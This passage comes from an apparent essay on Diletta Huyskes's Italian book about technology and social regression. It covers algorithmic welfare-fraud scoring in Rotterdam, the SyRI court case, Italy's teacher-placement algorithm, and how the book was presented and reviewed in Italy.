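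Van Schie and colleagues argue that the bias in Rotterdam could have been detected before the model was used. They went through its indicators, which included the number of children, a mother's age at her first birth and the length of her relationship, and connected them with a long history of suspicion towards single and migrant mothers in Dutch welfare policy. Almost none of the indicators had a direct causal link to fraud. Reviewing indicators this way is sensible and takes little effort, but it would have missed a lot. Age had by far the greatest weight in the model, at 100 against about 11 for the number of children, and the problem with age was that the training data included only 52 young people, which someone could find only by counting them.

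Someone also has to be able to stop the system. Rotterdam tested its system and found that some groups were overrepresented among the high-risk cases, but it removed some variables and kept using the system. Kersing (2026), in a Rotterdam doctoral thesis, warns that without enforceable safeguards such systems may erode the democratic legitimacy of city government. She also wants citizens' experience to inform design and evaluation, which is close to what Huyskes means by participation.

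Of all these remedies, organised pressure has the best record. In two Dutch cases, it helped get rid of a system, not just improve it. The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost* describes how a coalition that included a large trade union sued the Dutch state over SyRI, a system that combined government data to find possible benefit fraud. In 2020 the court ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life. Blokker (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal*, treats SyRI as the system behind the childcare scandal, but van Schie and colleagues list it separately, and the ruling did not give those parents their money back. Rotterdam suspended its model after a critical outside review and gave up risk scoring altogether after the journalists' report.

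### Italy's own scandal

Huyskes told Fondazione Bassetti that Italy had seen no protest movement of this kind and no scandal to awaken people's consciences. This was doubtful even in 2024. Under the "Buona Scuola" school reform of 2015, the government gave permanent posts to about 100,000 teachers on insecure contracts and used an algorithm to decide where they would work. The algorithm sent many of them across the country and sometimes placed teachers with lower scores ahead of those with higher ones. In 2019 an administrative court in Lazio called it a "serious administrative flaw" to leave such decisions to an algorithm whose results no human had checked.

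Teachers did organise. Molise Tabloid reports that the Gilda union went to court to obtain the source code and that four engineers found many anomalies in it. Huyskes discusses the affair at length in her 2025 article, where she calls it a cautionary example in Europe but says it led to little public debate about algorithms in government. This version of her remark is better, because Italy did have a scandal, but without the consequences of the Dutch one. The harm was also smaller, since a post 800 kilometres from home is a serious disruption, but less serious than a debt of 30,000 euros.

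The disputes over school posts have continued. In *Cub scuola assurdo l'algoritmo per entrate in ruolo e supplenze* (ANSA, 2023), another union called it absurd to use an algorithm to place more than 220,000 teachers, though its main complaint was that the ministry was running two rounds of appointments almost at once. *L'assegnazione degli incarichi nelle graduatorie provinciali per le supplenze* (Navilli, 2025) finds that the algorithm for supply teachers follows the ministry's rules. If so, teachers who find the results unfair need to get the rules changed, as Dutch parents did. Italy may also have avoided a worse scandal because its public bodies have automated less. *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration* (Galetta and Pinotti, 2023) concludes that these bodies make little use of such tools.

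## How the book was received in Italy

Huyskes presented the book at least three times in 2024, twice in Turin and once in Genoa. The Italian writing about it that is easy to find consists of a short review, an article based on an interview and a newsletter by someone who had shared a stage with her. All three are favourable, and no sustained criticism has surfaced in Italian news or on the web. This doesn't mean readers agreed with her, since newspapers ignore most books, and a radio programme, podcast or academic journal may have been more critical.

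### Presentations in Turin and Genoa

On 14 June 2024 Huyskes discussed the book with Alessandro Vespignani, a physicist known for modelling how epidemics spread. The free event, held in partnership with Il Saggiatore, took place at OGR Torino, a former railway works that is now a cultural centre. According to the invitation on Nexa's mailing list, the question for the evening was how people can build, interpret and steer new technologies so that yet another technological revolution does not bring yet another "involuzione", or regression, and more social exclusion. The wording implies that earlier revolutions had these effects, which is roughly the book's argument.

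Vespignani was an interesting choice of conversation partner because his field is prediction. Epidemic models and fraud models both turn data about people into forecasts, but an epidemic model usually estimates how many people will fall ill, while a fraud model is used to pick out individuals for investigation. Someone could therefore accept epidemic models and still reject fraud models. There seems to be no public recording or report of the conversation, so it isn't clear whether the two discussed this difference.

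The Genoa presentation took place on 27 October at Palazzo Ducale, as part of the city's annual science festival and again in partnership with the publisher. In the programme, Festival della Scienza's *Sfide* (2024), the organisers recommend the talk for people aged 16 and over and promise that Huyskes will get the audience to reflect on how to stop technological revolutions from causing social regression. The question is almost the same as in Turin, and most of the entry closely follows the publisher's synopsis.

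The organisers listed Huyskes's talk under social sciences. They listed that day's other main AI events, including a lecture by the computer scientist Nello Cristianini on whether machines can think, under "robotics and AI". A round table on science in the age of AI began in the same building half an hour before her talk, so some visitors probably had to choose between the two. The social sciences label is accurate for a book by a sociologist. But Huyskes wants engineers to consider social effects as part of their own work, and an engineer who looked only under "robotics and AI" would have missed her talk.

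The programme names only Huyskes, but evalosapeva introduced her and wrote about the evening in a newsletter. She says the meeting inspired that issue, but the rest of it is her own essay on neutrality, and she doesn't report what Huyskes said or what the audience asked.

Bergantino (2024), in *MEMENTO*, announced a third presentation, on 11 December, at the Nexa Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at the Politecnico di Torino. It was the 178th "Nexa Wednesday", and people could attend in person or online. The meeting had the same title as the book, and the announcement lists no other speaker and no question for discussion. Of the three audiences, this one was probably best placed to raise detailed objections, but the announcement came out beforehand, so we can't tell from it whether anyone did.

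### What readers took from the book

The article in Startupbusiness, an Italian site about startups and innovation, is the closest thing to a review. The reviewer takes two warnings from the book. People may accept tools that are effective only by the standards of the process that produced them, and they may use technology to replace human judgement rather than complement it, handing over responsibility for decisions along with the work. In the reviewer's reading, old prejudices enter each new technology, and people repeat the same mistakes faster and on a larger scale. The remedy is to study the social history of technology and find where technical progress can also produce social progress, "which is not happening today".

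The review is a fair summary for readers who build companies, but it contains little assessment. The reviewer doesn't ask whether the microwave supports the general argument, and repeats the book's doubtful figure about men and housework without checking it. The reviewer also gives a strange account of the Dutch software, saying that the authorities designed it to prevent "dangerous social drifts" among certain categories of citizens. This presents the authorities' suspicion of those citizens as a neutral description of the software's purpose, yet in the next clause the reviewer calls the systems highly discriminatory. A critical reader might have noticed that the suspicion came before the software, which is a large part of Huyskes's point.

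Fondazione Bassetti, a Milan foundation that promotes responsibility in innovation, published an article based on an interview with Huyskes. It is useful for her own words but isn't an independent judgement of the book. The article opens with the claim that bicycles and AI were designed to discriminate. This isn't a translation error, because the same claim appears in the Italian version ("Sono state disegnate per farlo").

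The article stresses public participation and the people who design technology inside companies. Huyskes says active protest groups are essential when governments use technologies that affect citizens' lives, and points to the 1970s and 1980s, when such groups existed. The interviewer prefers cooperation, warning against "immobile rage against the 'big'" and suggesting that people work with companies, which Huyskes agrees with. Campaigners can both protest and work with companies, but the two approaches give people different amounts of power. A company can ignore what citizens say at a workshop it invited them to, while a protest group can demand that the company drop the product without waiting to be invited.

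Huyskes's argument about design teams is more specific than the general call for diversity common in this field. She objects on practical grounds to the habit of trying to turn computing experts into "hybrid figures" who also handle the social questions, because people with a particular training have particular objectives.

She also talks about privacy, which the other responses hardly mention. She says people think they run no risk because they have "nothing to hide", but once a company has profiled them invasively, anyone with bad intentions who gets access will "find everything already ready". This harm differs from those in most of her examples because correcting bias would not address it. A scoring system could treat every group equally and still leave behind a detailed file on each person.

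evalosapeva cites the book for the view that technology is never neutral, then adds a point of her own, that technologies affect society in ways nobody can predict. Her example is the bicycle's influence on women's clothes, which she follows, half joking, almost as far as the miniskirt. She recommends an interview with the economist Simon Johnson in the same issue, for his warning that history is much more complicated than inventors' promises of astonishing effects.

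This is hard to reconcile with the interview, where Huyskes asks designers to "think about the risks first" and do everything to reduce them. If a technology's effects are as unpredictable as evalosapeva believes, designers will miss many of them however conscientious they are. Both are probably right, but about different effects. A tax office can check whether a model gives foreigners worse scores before using it. A bicycle maker in 1885 could not have tested how bicycles would affect hemlines. Somebody has to keep watching for this second kind of effect after the product is on sale, which the interview discusses much less than design.

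Unforeseen effects are also weaker evidence against neutrality than evalosapeva suggests. She takes her definition of neutrality from an Italian dictionary, "not taking a position" in a dispute, and gives Switzerland as the model. By that definition, a consequence that surprised everyone doesn't show that the makers took a side. She is more careful about algorithms, saying that programmers put prejudices in without knowing it or that the prejudices come from the data. This is much milder than the "precise choices" of the publisher's synopsis, which she quotes with approval a few lines earlier.

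Feminism gets surprisingly little attention in this coverage. The publisher presents the rediscovery of feminist research as the source of the book's lesson, but the Turin invitation and the Festival della Scienza entry both leave it out. Fondazione Bassetti's article never uses the word "feminism". Startupbusiness mentions it once, in a list of subjects, and evalosapeva says that Huyskes writes from an openly feminist perspective but doesn't explain what that adds. None of them names a feminist scholar of technology. Short texts have to leave something out, and organisers may have thought that AI would attract more people. Still, someone who knew the book only from this coverage would take it for a general work on the ethics of AI and miss the feminist research that sets it apart.

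### Foreign rights and later use

It is unclear whether later Italian books on AI cite Huyskes's book or how far they draw on it. On 12 September 2024 newitalianbooks, a site connected with the encyclopaedia publisher Treccani, listed the book with a contact at Il Saggiatore for foreign rights. uklitag, which appears to be a literary agency, also has a page in English about the book.

Neither page mentions a translation, and there is no sign that one has been published. The book also has no settled English title. The English version of the Startupbusiness review uses *Technology of Revolution*, the agency calls it *Technology of Revolutions*, and the English version of the interview uses *Technology of the Revolution*.

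The agency's text also contains a mistranslation. The Italian synopsis plays on "rivoluzioni" and "involuzioni", and its last sentence says that the book makes readers think about how to keep technological revolutions from leading to social regression. The translation on newitalianbooks is correct, but in the version on uklitag, the aim is to make sure that technological revolutions "do not lead to social revolutions". A foreign publisher who read only that page would think Huyskes wanted to prevent social change.
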